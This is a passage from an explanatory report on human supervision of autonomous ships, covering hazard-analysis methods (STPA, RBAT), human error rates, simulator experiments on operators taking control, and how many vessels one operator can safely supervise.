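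The team won with 52 points out of 60, to the runner-up's 39. The contest results aren't enough to determine how much of that lead came from the design method, since the teams also differed in other ways, such as how well their robots walked. The winning approach also required a lot of one person's attention. In the hose task, the operator paused the scripts an average of nine times per run to check the robot's work. Runs lasted at most 30 minutes, so that is at least one pause every three or four minutes. One operator could not supervise four ships that closely.

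### The argument for a tool

In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Ben Shneiderman rejects human teams as the model for machines. He prefers the terms *tele-bot*, for a device under human control, and *supertool*. He does not object to automation itself. NASA's Mars rovers can detect and avoid obstacles by themselves, but he regards them as advanced tools that people operate from a distance.

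His most important reason is responsibility. Computers are never legally or morally accountable, so he wants language that makes clear which people are. He notes that the US Air Force changed its term for vehicles from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" for this purpose. Under the IMO Code, the master stays responsible whatever anyone calls the software. But if an incident report stated that "the team" had chosen a manoeuvre, investigators might find it harder to establish who had approved it.

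Shneiderman also thinks that the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do better. He describes a rescue robot whose designers had it text operators descriptions of what its camera showed, although the picture would have conveyed more detail faster. A ship that described nearby traffic in a chat window would have the same flaw if a radar plot could show it at a glance.

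His other concern is false expectations. He quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded, "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from the team. They expected people to react badly when a robot described as a teammate could not fill a human role.

Nass had earlier helped to show how easily people accept a computer as a partner. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some of the 56 people in a laboratory experiment that they and the computer were interdependent. These participants were more open to the computer's influence, rated its information more highly and conformed to it more. This is good evidence for Shneiderman's concern, because trust that rises after a few words of introduction has little to do with what the machine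 can do.

Shneiderman's argument about responsibility is weaker against coactive design, which does not depend on the word "teammate". Johnson and colleagues illustrate interdependence with a railway engine and a cargo car, an example that does not imply the car is responsible for anything. Some of Shneiderman's examples also fit shipping poorly. Dozens of people run the systems on the Mars rovers, and a surgeon guides a surgical robot throughout an operation. A remote ship operator, by contrast, may have to understand one ship's situation after an hour of looking at other ships, and calling the ship a tool does not make that easier.

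### Experiments with software in the team

Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reviewed 76 articles with evidence on teams of people and software. They counted only teams whose members depended on one another and in which the software had its own role and some freedom to act. They found clear and consistent findings in some areas, but wanted more research on how a team's inputs lead to its outcomes.

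One series of experiments used a simulated drone with a crew of three: a pilot, a navigator and a photographer. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes an experiment in which the crews communicated by text. Some crews were all novices, others had a human expert as pilot and novices in the other two roles, and in the rest the pilot was a program that simulated human thinking. Each session lasted about six and a half hours.

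*Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions* reports that the crews with the synthetic pilot performed as well as the all-novice crews but worse than those with an expert. For ships, the expert crews are the more relevant comparison, because the software takes over work that qualified officers do now. The crews with the synthetic pilot also sent less information before anyone asked for it. In another study with the same task, synthetic teammates responded more slowly to changes and tended to take longer to process targets than all-human teams.

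Teams that mixed people and machines also struggled with unexpected events. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* describes a three-person reconnaissance experiment in which people working with an artificial agent communicated more rigidly than all-human teams, which led to worse performance when something unexpected happened. Josten (2026) reported a similar pattern in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications on remote maritime work and comparable fields. Mixed teams scored significantly lower on a measure of coordinated awareness and had difficulty reorganising when they met new problems. Josten warns that delays and limited bandwidth between ship and shore could make this worse.

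These results do not apply directly to a remote operations centre. The drone crews worked with the program as a colleague in another role, while a ship's operator supervises the software and can overrule it. The synthetic pilot was also built on ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought that is much older than today's language models. Newer software would probably converse less rigidly, but it might still fail to offer the right information unprompted, because that requires anticipating what someone else needs.

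Josten describes an experiment in which participants who believed their hidden human teammate was an AI rated the team's shared thinking lower, even though the belief had no significant effect on how well their understanding of the task matched. But Schelble and colleagues cite experiments in which performance tended to suffer when people viewed an agent as a tool rather than a teammate. Together with the 1996 experiment, these findings suggest that calling a machine a "teammate" can both improve cooperation and encourage undeserved trust. A company may have little control over how people see the machine, since *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate.

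### Where the choice changes the design

The two sides disagree much less about what the operator's screen should show. The interface that won the robotics contest showed a virtual arm that turned green if the real arm could reach a position and red if it couldn't. Johnson and colleagues count this as observability and predictability, but it is also the kind of informative display that Shneiderman recommends. He accepts that designers can build proven features of the teammate approach into devices that people control.

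Supporters of teaming often keep a person in charge. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) describes military teams in which people delegate tasks but keep overall control of the mission. In the experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, one person monitored four "agent teammates" and could change their decisions even in the most autonomous condition, which amounts to supervisory control. Maritime research also mixes teaming with supervision. *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues) describes future seafarers as both "remote supervisors and collaborative partners".

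The two views differ more on when the software should prompt the operator. A teammate would judge what the operator needs to know and hold back the rest. Shneiderman admires the terminals that financial traders use, where each kind of information stays in a fixed place so users know where to look. A fixed layout is more predictable, but it doesn't help an operator who is looking at another ship. A centre that gives each operator several ships therefore needs some prompting, and has to accept that the software will sometimes misjudge what is important.

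They also differ on how far the software should challenge an order. Suppose an operator orders a turn to port, but the operator's screen is several seconds behind and the ship's radar has just detected a small boat on that side. Under both views, the software could warn the operator. Klein and colleagues also want software to negotiate goals, so it might propose a later turn and wait for an answer. Shneiderman's emphasis on human control suggests that the software should display the warning clearly and carry out the order. At 18 knots, a ship covers about 93 metres during a ten-second exchange, which rarely matters in open water but could be dangerous in a narrow channel.

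Refusal is harder to settle. Under the Basic Compact, a party that is "unable or unwilling" to take part fully must signal this. A human officer may be unwilling because of conscience or better knowledge. A ship's refusal would more likely come from a limit its designers set, such as a ban on turning towards charted shallows, and a tool can have such limits too. The practical issue is whether the operator can override the limit. If not, the master would be responsible for a software decision that nobody could reverse. The IMO Code calls for an override that works immediately.

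But an operator with outdated information can give an order that the software correctly flags as a mistake. One compromise is for the ship to display the reason for the warning, then carry out the order if the operator confirms it with a second, deliberate action. The designers would have to test this with operators who had already seen many false warnings, because people used to clicking through warnings may click through a correct one.

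## How safety analysts count on the operator

Designers of an autonomous ship have to show the flag state what would stop a fault or mistake from causing an accident. The operator is usually one of the safeguards. To find out how far they can rely on the operator, analysts carry out a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and the safeguards that could prevent it. Listing "the operator intervenes" as a safeguard is easier than showing that the operator would know about the problem in time and still have working equipment.

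### A missed kayak

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is approaching the coast at 12 knots and a kayaker is paddling across its path. The kayak doesn't show up on radar, so the navigation software has no record of it and keeps the ship on course. A camera on the bow shows the kayak as a small shape among the waves. The operator ashore can see the camera image but is also watching three other ships.

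*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding the ways a situation like this could lead to an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that older methods look mainly for components that fail, although accidents can also happen when every component meets its requirements. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, their sensors gave a false signal of touchdown, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signal, but the software requirements did not mention it. An accident in the kayak example would not require a broken component either, since the radar and the software may both be working as specified, and the operator may have a good reason to be looking at another ship.

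Analysts start with the loss they want to prevent, here the kayaker's death, and the hazard that could lead to it. They then draw the control loop. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a controller that sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next command based on its beliefs about the process. The operator is a controller whose commands are overrides and whose feedback consists of charts, camera images and alarms. The operator wrongly believes the water ahead is clear. The software's model contains the same error, so it raises no alarm that could correct the operator's belief.

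The next step is to list unsafe commands. An earlier version, Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020), sorts them into four types: a needed command that nobody gives, a command that causes the hazard, a command given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and a command that stops too soon or lasts too long. Analysts describe the circumstances along with the command. In an example from Thomas's *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025), a computer shifts a vehicle into park, which is dangerous only because the vehicle is moving. An override can likewise be right or wrong depending on the traffic.

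For the kayak, the analysis might look like this:

| Unsafe action by the operator | Possible cause | Resulting design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None: does not override while the ship is heading for the kayak | No alarm sounds, and the operator is looking at another ship | Where kayaks are common, someone watches this ship continuously, or a detector that does not need radar raises an alarm |
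| Wrong: turns into the kayak's path | The video is several seconds old | The screen shows the age of the image and previews the ordered track |
| Too early: turns before checking other traffic and gets in a ferry's way | The camera's view is too narrow to show the ferry | The camera image and the surrounding traffic appear side by side |
| Too late: gives the order when the ship can no longer turn clear | The operator spends a minute working out what the shape is | The operator can slow the ship with one action before identifying the object |
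| Stops too soon: returns control before the kayak is clear | The software still has no record of the kayak and steers back to its route | The operator can mark an object for the software to avoid |

In the last row, the operator notices the kayak and turns in time, but the ship still hits it. An analyst who considered only whether the operator would notice the kayak would overlook this case.

Most of these requirements are for the designers. Leveson and Thomas show why with the example of a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than they needed to. Stronger pedals or more training would not have fixed the cause. Remote operators also can't feel the ship move, which may explain some of what looks like poor ship handling.

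According to Leveson and Thomas, in comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. They advocate the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. A longer list of scenarios is useful to a designer, but it does not show which of the five rows is most likely to lead to a death.

### Where unsafe actions cluster

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2026) covers 100 studies and finds that unsafe human actions on autonomous ships are concentrated around transfers of control and emergencies. The operator may take control needlessly, at the wrong time or not at all. Once steering, the operator may set the wrong rudder angle, or there may be confusion over who is doing what.

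The review distinguishes five situations:

1. The software detects a danger, and the operator accepts its solution.
2. The software detects a danger, but the operator rejects its solution and takes over.
3. The software detects a danger but has no solution, so the operator takes over.
4. Only the operator detects the danger.
5. Neither of them detects it.

The missed kayak belongs to the fourth situation if the operator happens to look at the camera image, and to the fifth if not. Better alarms for known dangers would not help in either situation.

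Zhang and colleagues also cite an analysis by Cheng, Utne and colleagues that identified about 51% more scenarios involving decisions under direct remote control than under supervision. That figure counts the scenarios analysts wrote down, regardless of how often each one happens, if at all. Designers can therefore use it to decide where to look for problems, but not to estimate how often operators make mistakes.

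### The operator as a layer of protection

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) goes further by rating how well the safeguards work. DNV, a company that classifies and certifies ships, developed it for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) between 2020 and 2024 to help EU governments assess early designs. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization*, a draft for a meeting in mid-2023, proposed the tool for the risk assessment section of the MASS Code. The Code that IMO adopted defines an "agent", which can be human or software, in almost the same words as RBAT.

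*RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure, in which analysts go through the ship's functions and list unsafe conditions, using prompts much like those in STPA. They then combine three ratings: how bad the worst outcome would be, how often the ship is exposed to the danger, and how effective the safeguards are. They do not normally estimate how often the unsafe condition arises, because design errors in software have no reliable failure rate.

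A function with little ability to recover from its own faults is rated "low" for safeguards. Built-in detection and recovery can raise this to "moderate". Each additional safeguard that works regardless of the cause then adds one level, up to "extremely high" for four.

Human intervention can be one of these safeguards if analysts judge that the operator could perceive the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. They look for hindrances such as misleading information, conflicting goals or too little time. The safeguard must also be independent of the original failure and of the other safeguards. A weakness of the method is that the result is pass or fail, so an operator who would succeed nine times in ten could receive the same credit as one who would almost never fail.

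The credit also depends on the operator's job. In *active supervision* a person watches a function continuously, while in *passive supervision* the person is available and responds to alarms. Only active supervision counts as a safeguard for the kayak, because no alarm will sound. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect passive supervision to lower the safeguard rating by one level in many scenarios.

One operator can take part in several safeguards, but analysts may count each way of detecting the problem only once. In a worked example, a ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. There are three safeguards on paper:

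- The navigation system avoids the danger when its grounding and collision system detects it.
- An operator notices the danger on the camera or radar and intervenes.
- An operator responds to a grounding alarm from the electronic chart.

The analysts gave credit for only the first two, because a single fault could defeat both the chart alarm and the automatic system. They also gave no credit for backup controls such as a joystick or an emergency shutdown of the thrusters, which are useless until someone knows there is a problem.

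A five-knot speed limit may reduce a collision between two ships from a fatal accident to one with injuries, but a large ship can kill a kayaker even at low speed. Kayakers also have fewer safeguards, because there is no radar alarm. Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that the remaining risk in this kind of assessment may therefore be higher for kayaks than for ships, even though the ship meets kayaks less often.

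RBAT assesses one ship at a time, so analysts have to consider separately what happens when one operator supervises several. If two ships enter port together, the operator can hardly watch both continuously, and analysts may no longer be able to count on safeguards that depend on active supervision. The company could stagger the arrivals or redesign the ships so that passive supervision is enough, but the redesigned ships would need another way to detect kayaks.

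An earlier study for EMSA, *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), looked at three uncrewed ships with one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore. It used the results of a two-day workshop with industry experts to map how a collision could happen. A major concern was that the ship might fail to detect an object, since there would be no alarm and the operator's attention would be divided. The operator also relies largely on the same data as the software, and so can help only if that data includes something a person can interpret and the software cannot. This is a good reason to give operators a clear camera image as well as the software's list of detected objects.

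Øie and colleagues also recommend that when one ship has a critical event, the others automatically enter a fallback state. That would free the operator to deal with the emergency, though in a busy strait it could leave several ships stopped in other vessels' way.

### As safe as a ship with a crew?

RBAT often gives a medium risk rating, because few scenarios have many independent safeguards. When it does, Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend imagining the same problem on a ship with a normal crew. If the two cases are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable.

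The central question of the University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project was whether anyone can assure that autonomous ships monitored from a centre ashore are as safe as crewed ones. It studied how operators ashore can detect and diagnose a ship's hazardous deviations in time to act. Diagnosis matters because autonomous ships are designed to leave their planned route when they detect danger, so an operator who sees a ship turn unexpectedly has to work out whether it is avoiding something or going wrong.

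The answer may well depend on the problem. An engine failure in mid-ocean sets off an alarm and can leave hours to respond, so a centre ashore might handle the decisions, though not the repairs, as well as a crew would. The kayak is harder, because the centre needs a camera and a radio link to see it, while an officer on the bridge can see it through the window. Officers miss kayaks too, so the centre's designers only need evidence that it misses no more of them than a bridge crew would.

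### Why the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Some analysts do put numbers on the operator. The figures in this example are assumptions:

- The ship asks for help once every 100 hours.
- The operator fails to respond adequately to 1 request in 20.

On average, one request goes unhandled every 100 × 20 = 2,000 hours. A ship at sea for 6,000 hours a year would have three such requests a year. Not all of them would lead to accidents, since a fallback state might still keep the ship safe.

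This calculation assumes that the operator is just as likely to succeed whatever caused the request. But suppose that an electrical fault shuts down the ship's radar and also its satellite antenna. The software needs help because it has lost the radar, and the operator cannot give any because the link is dead. If a share *s* of all requests has a cause like this, the proportion that goes unhandled is

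*s + (1 − s) × 1/20*

| Requests whose cause also cuts off the operator | Requests unhandled | Hours between unhandled requests | Hours if the operator never made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2,000 | No unhandled requests |
| 1 in 10 | 14.5% | About 690 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 52.5% | About 190 | 200 |

If one request in ten has a shared cause, unhandled requests are almost three times as frequent as in the simple calculation. Even an operator who never made a mistake would leave one request unhandled every 1,000 hours, twice the rate in the original estimate. More training cannot fix this, but a separate power supply for the antenna might.

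A shared sensor fault can be worse because it may produce no request. If someone transmits false satellite signals, the software and the operator's chart can both show the ship in the middle of the channel while it drifts towards rocks. The estimate of one request per 100 hours excludes such cases. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend comparing satellite positions with a system that works on a different principle, such as one that tracks the ship's own motion. A second satellite receiver from another manufacturer may not be enough, because both receivers may have been built to similar requirements and fail in the same way.

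Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft manufacturer that calculated that a cell in its battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A system for clearing smoke should have limited the effects, but the battery malfunction also shut down that system's power unit.

### Where human error rates come from

Leveson and Thomas object to any use of failure probabilities for people and software because, they argue, those failures are not random in the way the mathematics requires. Many other analysts use *human reliability analysis*, which breaks a task into steps, identifies what could go wrong at each one, and estimates how likely that is. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend it when they are unsure whether an operator would succeed. Zhang and colleagues name two of the methods, THERP and SPAR-H, both from the nuclear industry.

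An analyst can use SPAR-H to produce an error rate for a job with almost no history. The analyst starts with a standard rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem or 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the displays. A highly complex diagnosis has a factor of 5, which gives the 1 in 20 of the example above. If the time is also barely adequate, a further factor of 10 raises the rate to 1 in 2. That one judgement about time would mean unhandled requests occur every 200 hours instead of every 2,000.

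The standard rates may also be unsuitable because a reactor crew works as a team on one plant with detailed procedures, while a remote operator may be alone with four ships. Analysts can ask experts to adjust the figures or combine their judgements in a *Bayesian network*, a model of how different causes affect one another's probability. Zhang and colleagues see it as an advantage that such networks do not need a large record of past accidents, but without that record, the reliability of the result depends on the experts' judgements.

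Trying a range of error rates therefore makes more sense than defending a single one. If a design is acceptable when operators fail 1 time in 20 but not when they fail 1 time in 5, the regulator knows what a simulator test has to show.

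## Simulator experiments on taking control and watching several vessels

A simulator lets researchers put many operators through the same near-collision and count how many fail. Few researchers have done this for remotely supervised ships, and the most detailed figures come from one experiment with 32 participants at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the main results. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the experiment to estimate how likely operators are to make particular errors.

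### A ferry caught between two boats

The participants supervised a simulated copy of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed back and forth autonomously at 3 knots, while other boats travelled along the canal at about 5 knots.

In the scenario Cheng and colleagues analysed, a boat comes within 40 metres and the ferry slows to a stop to let it pass. This leaves the ferry in the path of a second boat. The software can avoid one boat but not two, so the second boat will hit the ferry unless the operator switches to manual control and steers clear with a joystick. As with the missed kayak, nothing has broken. The ferry is in danger because it stopped as designed.

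The researchers varied five factors, each with two settings:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Licensed navigator | Regular video game player |
| Monitoring time before the incident | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Number of ferries | One | Three |
| Time available to act | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available | Not available |

The time available depended on where the second boat started. At 5 knots, it covers about 154 metres in 60 seconds and 51 metres in 20 seconds.

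Each participant dealt with two incidents, always a handover first and then a takeover. The experiment can't show which is harder, because by the second incident participants had already practised once and had good reason to expect another.

### What 32 people can show

Five factors with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, the same as the number of participants. Veitch and colleagues call this a *randomized factorial design*. Researchers vary all the factors together, rather than one at a time, and assign the combinations at random. Whether a participant is a navigator cannot be assigned at random, however, so navigators and non-navigators may also differ in age or other ways.

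This design uses every participant in every comparison. The same 32 people provide 16 results with one ferry and 16 with three, as well as 16 with 20 seconds and 16 with 60. Testing each factor in a separate experiment would take far more people.

The disadvantage is that the groups shrink quickly when researchers test how factors interact. To find out whether watching three ferries is a problem mainly when time is short, they have to compare groups of eight. Adding a third factor reduces the groups to four.

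Even a comparison of two groups of 16 people can reliably detect only large effects. If a factor shifts performance by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a medium effect, a simple comparison of groups this size would detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time. A factor may still matter if an experiment like this finds no effect.

### Time mattered most

Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had little time or lacked decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored, but this had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

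Cheng and colleagues provide the figures. They list the fifth factor as a "pre-warning", an on-screen request to take control. When participants had 60 seconds, all of them took control before the collision would have happened. When they had 20 seconds, the share who did so depended heavily on the other conditions:

| With 20 seconds available | Request shown | No request |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% |
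| Three ferries, heavier traffic | 75% | 0% |

If the participants were spread evenly across the conditions, each percentage comes from only four people. On that assumption, among people who had 20 seconds, five of the eight with three ferries were late, compared with one of the eight with one ferry. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence about the effect of the number of ferries. The evidence about the effect of time is stronger, because six of the 16 people with 20 seconds were late and none of the 16 with 60 seconds were. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

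Using a statistical test that considers all five factors together, Cheng and colleagues found that the time available (p < 0.0001), the request (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035) significantly affected how long people took. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

However, some of the counts are inconsistent. An even spread implies six late transfers of control, but Cheng and colleagues elsewhere exclude ten sessions in which the collision happened before the operator took control. The percentages are therefore best treated as approximate. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data from the 32 trials, so other researchers can check the figures.

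Participants with one ferry monitored fewer than ten other boats, while those with three monitored fifteen. Those with three also had to switch the main view between ferries and work out which one needed help first. The experiment therefore shows that handling more ferries in heavier traffic is harder, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the extra ferries themselves. A better screen layout might remove some of the difficulty.

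### Pressing the button in time is not enough

Cheng and colleagues also checked how much room the operator had left. They counted a transfer of control as adequate only if both boats were still further away than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. According to their model, an operator had a 69% chance of taking control in time and with enough room when given 60 seconds, and a 20% chance when given 20 seconds.

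Operators often did worse once they were steering. In the model, 12% of the manual steering across all conditions was adequate, 75% was inadequate and 13% was a failure. The standard for adequate steering was strict because operators had to keep both boats more than 15 metres away and have a plan, which the researchers checked in interviews. Much of the "inadequate" steering therefore avoided a collision, but three sessions ended in one after the operator had taken control. These results fit the theory that operators who have been out of the loop may respond quickly and still do the wrong thing.

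The test found that monitoring time affected how well people steered, but those who had monitored longer did better, which is the opposite of what you would expect from boredom. Among people who had 20 seconds and took control before a collision, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes kept a good distance from both boats, compared with none of those who had monitored for five minutes. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Bainbridge expected attention to start failing after about half an hour, so even the longer sessions may have ended before the problem became serious.

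The experiment also left out two of the most worrying errors, which are failing to watch the screens and failing to notice an alarm. Cheng and colleagues listed both as possible operator errors but didn't measure them, because they had told participants to keep monitoring and had made sure they could see and hear the request. This is a sensible way to study what people do once they are paying attention. But a real operator may be reading a message about another ship, so the failure rates from this experiment are probably too low for a real watch.

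### Whether navigators have an advantage

The comparison between navigators and gamers is easy to over-interpret. The two groups showed no detectable difference in how long they took to take control (p = 0.99), even though 11 of the 16 navigators held the highest class of certificate, which allows them to command ships of any size.

In an earlier version of the main paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that background mattered in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, and that gamers had the advantage. The published version reports that neither group excelled. Because the result changed between versions, it is a weak basis for deciding whom to hire.

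The task may also have favoured gamers. Steering an 8-metre ferry away from two boats with a joystick is more like playing a video game than like bringing a large cargo ship into port, which requires understanding the collision rules, the effects of wind and current, and what other officers mean on the radio. The experiment suggests that gamers can learn to avoid an immediate collision, but it did not test most of what the STCW qualifications in IMO's Code are meant to cover.

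### How long people need to take control

Researchers know much more about drivers. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues published a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combined the results of 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars. In most of them, drivers took a few seconds on average. Drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent or when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

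People take over more slowly when they have more time, so designers can't treat takeover time as a fixed human limit. Practice effects are a problem for experiments because a participant who has just dealt with one failure is no longer like a driver who hasn't seen one for months.

Most of these studies measured when the driver braked, steered or otherwise took control. Later studies examined how long drivers need to recover their attention. Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) found that drivers may need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road ahead as they would in normal manual driving. A car may therefore detect that the driver has taken control well before the driver is fully aware of the traffic. Researchers have also begun to question fixed time limits for taking control, as in Liang's dissertation *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026).

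People seem to need longer to take control on the water. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) ran a first experiment with highly automated inland vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that taking control can require more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For ocean-going ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues) gives estimates in minutes, based on expert knowledge rather than an experiment.

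These figures measure different things, so the ranking from cars to canal boats to ocean-going ships is only approximate. A driver can look up and see the road, but an officer returning to the bridge may first have to walk there, and a remote operator has to find the right ship on a screen. The NTNU participants had it relatively easy because they were already at the controls and watching. If the even spread is right, more than a third of them still failed to take control within 20 seconds.

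If people need this long to take control, the ship has to do something sensible in the meantime. Christensen and colleagues built a system to do this. Its software checks that possible manoeuvres stay on the water, then overlays them on the camera image. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, chooses one cautious manoeuvre or holds the boat in position. The operator can override it immediately with a joystick.

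Such a model can respond to things that ordinary collision-avoidance software does not interpret, such as a flag showing that divers are in the water. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds understood the scenes almost as well as slower ones. This is fast enough to be useful if the operator needs more than 20 seconds, but 10 seconds is half of the shorter time budget in the canal. The researchers also ran the whole sequence, from the alert to the operator taking control, on a real boat in a harbour. They hope gaining time this way will eventually help one operator supervise several vessels, but they tested it with only one vessel.

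### From one vessel to several

Two smaller experiments also varied the number of vessels. For a master's thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) divided 13 people with some navigation experience into three groups, which monitored one, three or six vessels. Everyone went through four scenarios, of which the first was always uneventful, to build trust in the automation, and the other three contained planned incidents. People monitoring three or six vessels reported lower awareness and a higher workload than those monitoring one.

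The experiment had four or five people per group, so it could not establish a safe number of vessels. It also used an early version of the control centre's screens, which Arholm concluded did not support awareness of more than one vessel. The awareness result relies on participants' own ratings, which Endsley found to be a poor guide to actual awareness.

*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) reports two simulation exercises with gamers and navigators. Workload was again higher with three ships than with one. Higher workload is not necessarily dangerous, and an operator with one ship on an empty sea may have too little to do. To set a limit on ships per operator, a regulator needs to know when the extra work starts to cause missed or late interventions.

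The NTNU experiment comes closest to answering that, but it tested only one and three vessels, so it cannot show whether performance falls steadily or stays level with two vessels and drops at three. It also tested only one incident at a time, but the averages behind the formula for vessels per operator are least reliable when two vessels need help at once.

The MUNIN project's figure of six ships per operator has even less support. As Arholm describes the plan, the operator would actively monitor each ship in turn for five minutes and then passively monitor all six for half an hour. Each ship would get five minutes of close attention per hour, and for the other 55 minutes the operator would notice a problem only if an alarm sounded or something caught their eye. Arholm notes that the MUNIN report did not explain how the researchers had chosen this arrangement or tested it, and that the report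 marked its results as inconclusive.

In a larger simulation at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, 12 naval professionals spent two days operating a future frigate accompanied by four uncrewed vessels. They compared two ways of working while unexpected events happened, working from different places and talking over headsets. The setup was more realistic than one person with a joystick, but because a team of specialists ran the four vessels, it shows little about how many one person could manage.

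In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published demonstration that one operator could robustly supervise several vessels, with acceptable performance, in realistic conditions. The experiments described here don't demonstrate this either, because those that compared one vessel with several found that people did worse or had to work harder with several. But they don't show that it is impossible. In the canal, people supervising three ferries took control in time when they had 60 seconds, so a company could try to design its operations to ensure that operators never have only 20 seconds.

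A demonstration with real vessels may come from NTNU's Autoteaming project, which plans to run small autonomous ferries with passengers but no navigators on board, supervised from a remote control centre. The project describes this as a world first. It would provide evidence on supervising several vessels only if it showed what happens when one ferry needs help while the operator is busy with another.

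### Does more automation make recovery worse?

All of these experiments test how people cope with a given autonomous vessel. Most of the evidence on whether they would cope better with less automation comes from other fields.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload. But when the automation failed, they did worse and were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions as well as gathering and analysing information. An autonomous ship does this when its software decides on a turn by itself.

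Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) later tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find this trade-off. They argued that results from simplified laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work. Several researchers who worked on the meta-analysis replied that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested the effect. The dispute matters for ships because a remote operations centre is more like a nuclear control room than a typical laboratory task.

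Arholm cites two experiments, by May and colleagues (1993) and Oakley and colleagues (2003), in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Both support the direction of Endsley's automation conundrum, though neither involved ships.

In a small maritime experiment by Pazouki and colleagues (2018), which Arholm also describes, the automation failed without setting off an alarm. Some of the 12 participants had been trained on this kind of failure. Of those who had not, all but one missed it. Unannounced failures may be much more dangerous than the ferry experiment suggests, since the ferry participants knew they had to keep watching. The result is also encouraging in one way, because training is cheaper than redesigning a ship, but a larger experiment would have to show how much the training helps and how long the benefit lasts.

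The NTNU experiment shows which conditions make remote supervision harder, but not whether remote supervision is more or less safe than a conventional crew. All its participants supervised ferries that steered themselves, and no comparison group steered by hand throughout or was aboard a real ferry. The experiment therefore cannot resolve the disagreement about degrees of automation.

### What a convincing test would need

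Regulators who want to approve one operator for several ships could ask for harder versions of these experiments. The most obvious change is longer sessions, because a half-hour session produces little of the boredom of an ocean passage.

To make participants less certain that something will go wrong, researchers could include many complete watches with no incident. But each of those watches would use simulator time without giving researchers an intervention to measure.

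The participants should be the people who will do the job. Students and gamers are easier to recruit and may learn a new screen faster, but they have different habits. Professionals' habits are not always better. Arholm cites a study by Riley (1994) in which pilots were more likely than students to rely too much on automation, even though the task had nothing to do with flying.

Simulators also remove the danger, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Participants who know that nobody can be hurt may pay less attention. They may also be calmer and more willing to take control than real operators, who would have to justify an unnecessary emergency stop to their employer. Cheng and colleagues want to compare their findings with results from the real ferry, which would help show how far simulator results can be trusted.

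The hardest requirement is the number of tests. If every operator in a series succeeds, the regulator can still only conclude that the failure rate is probably below some limit. With 95% confidence and independent trials, the number of successes in a row that a company needs is:

| To show that operators fail less often than | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 5 | 14 |
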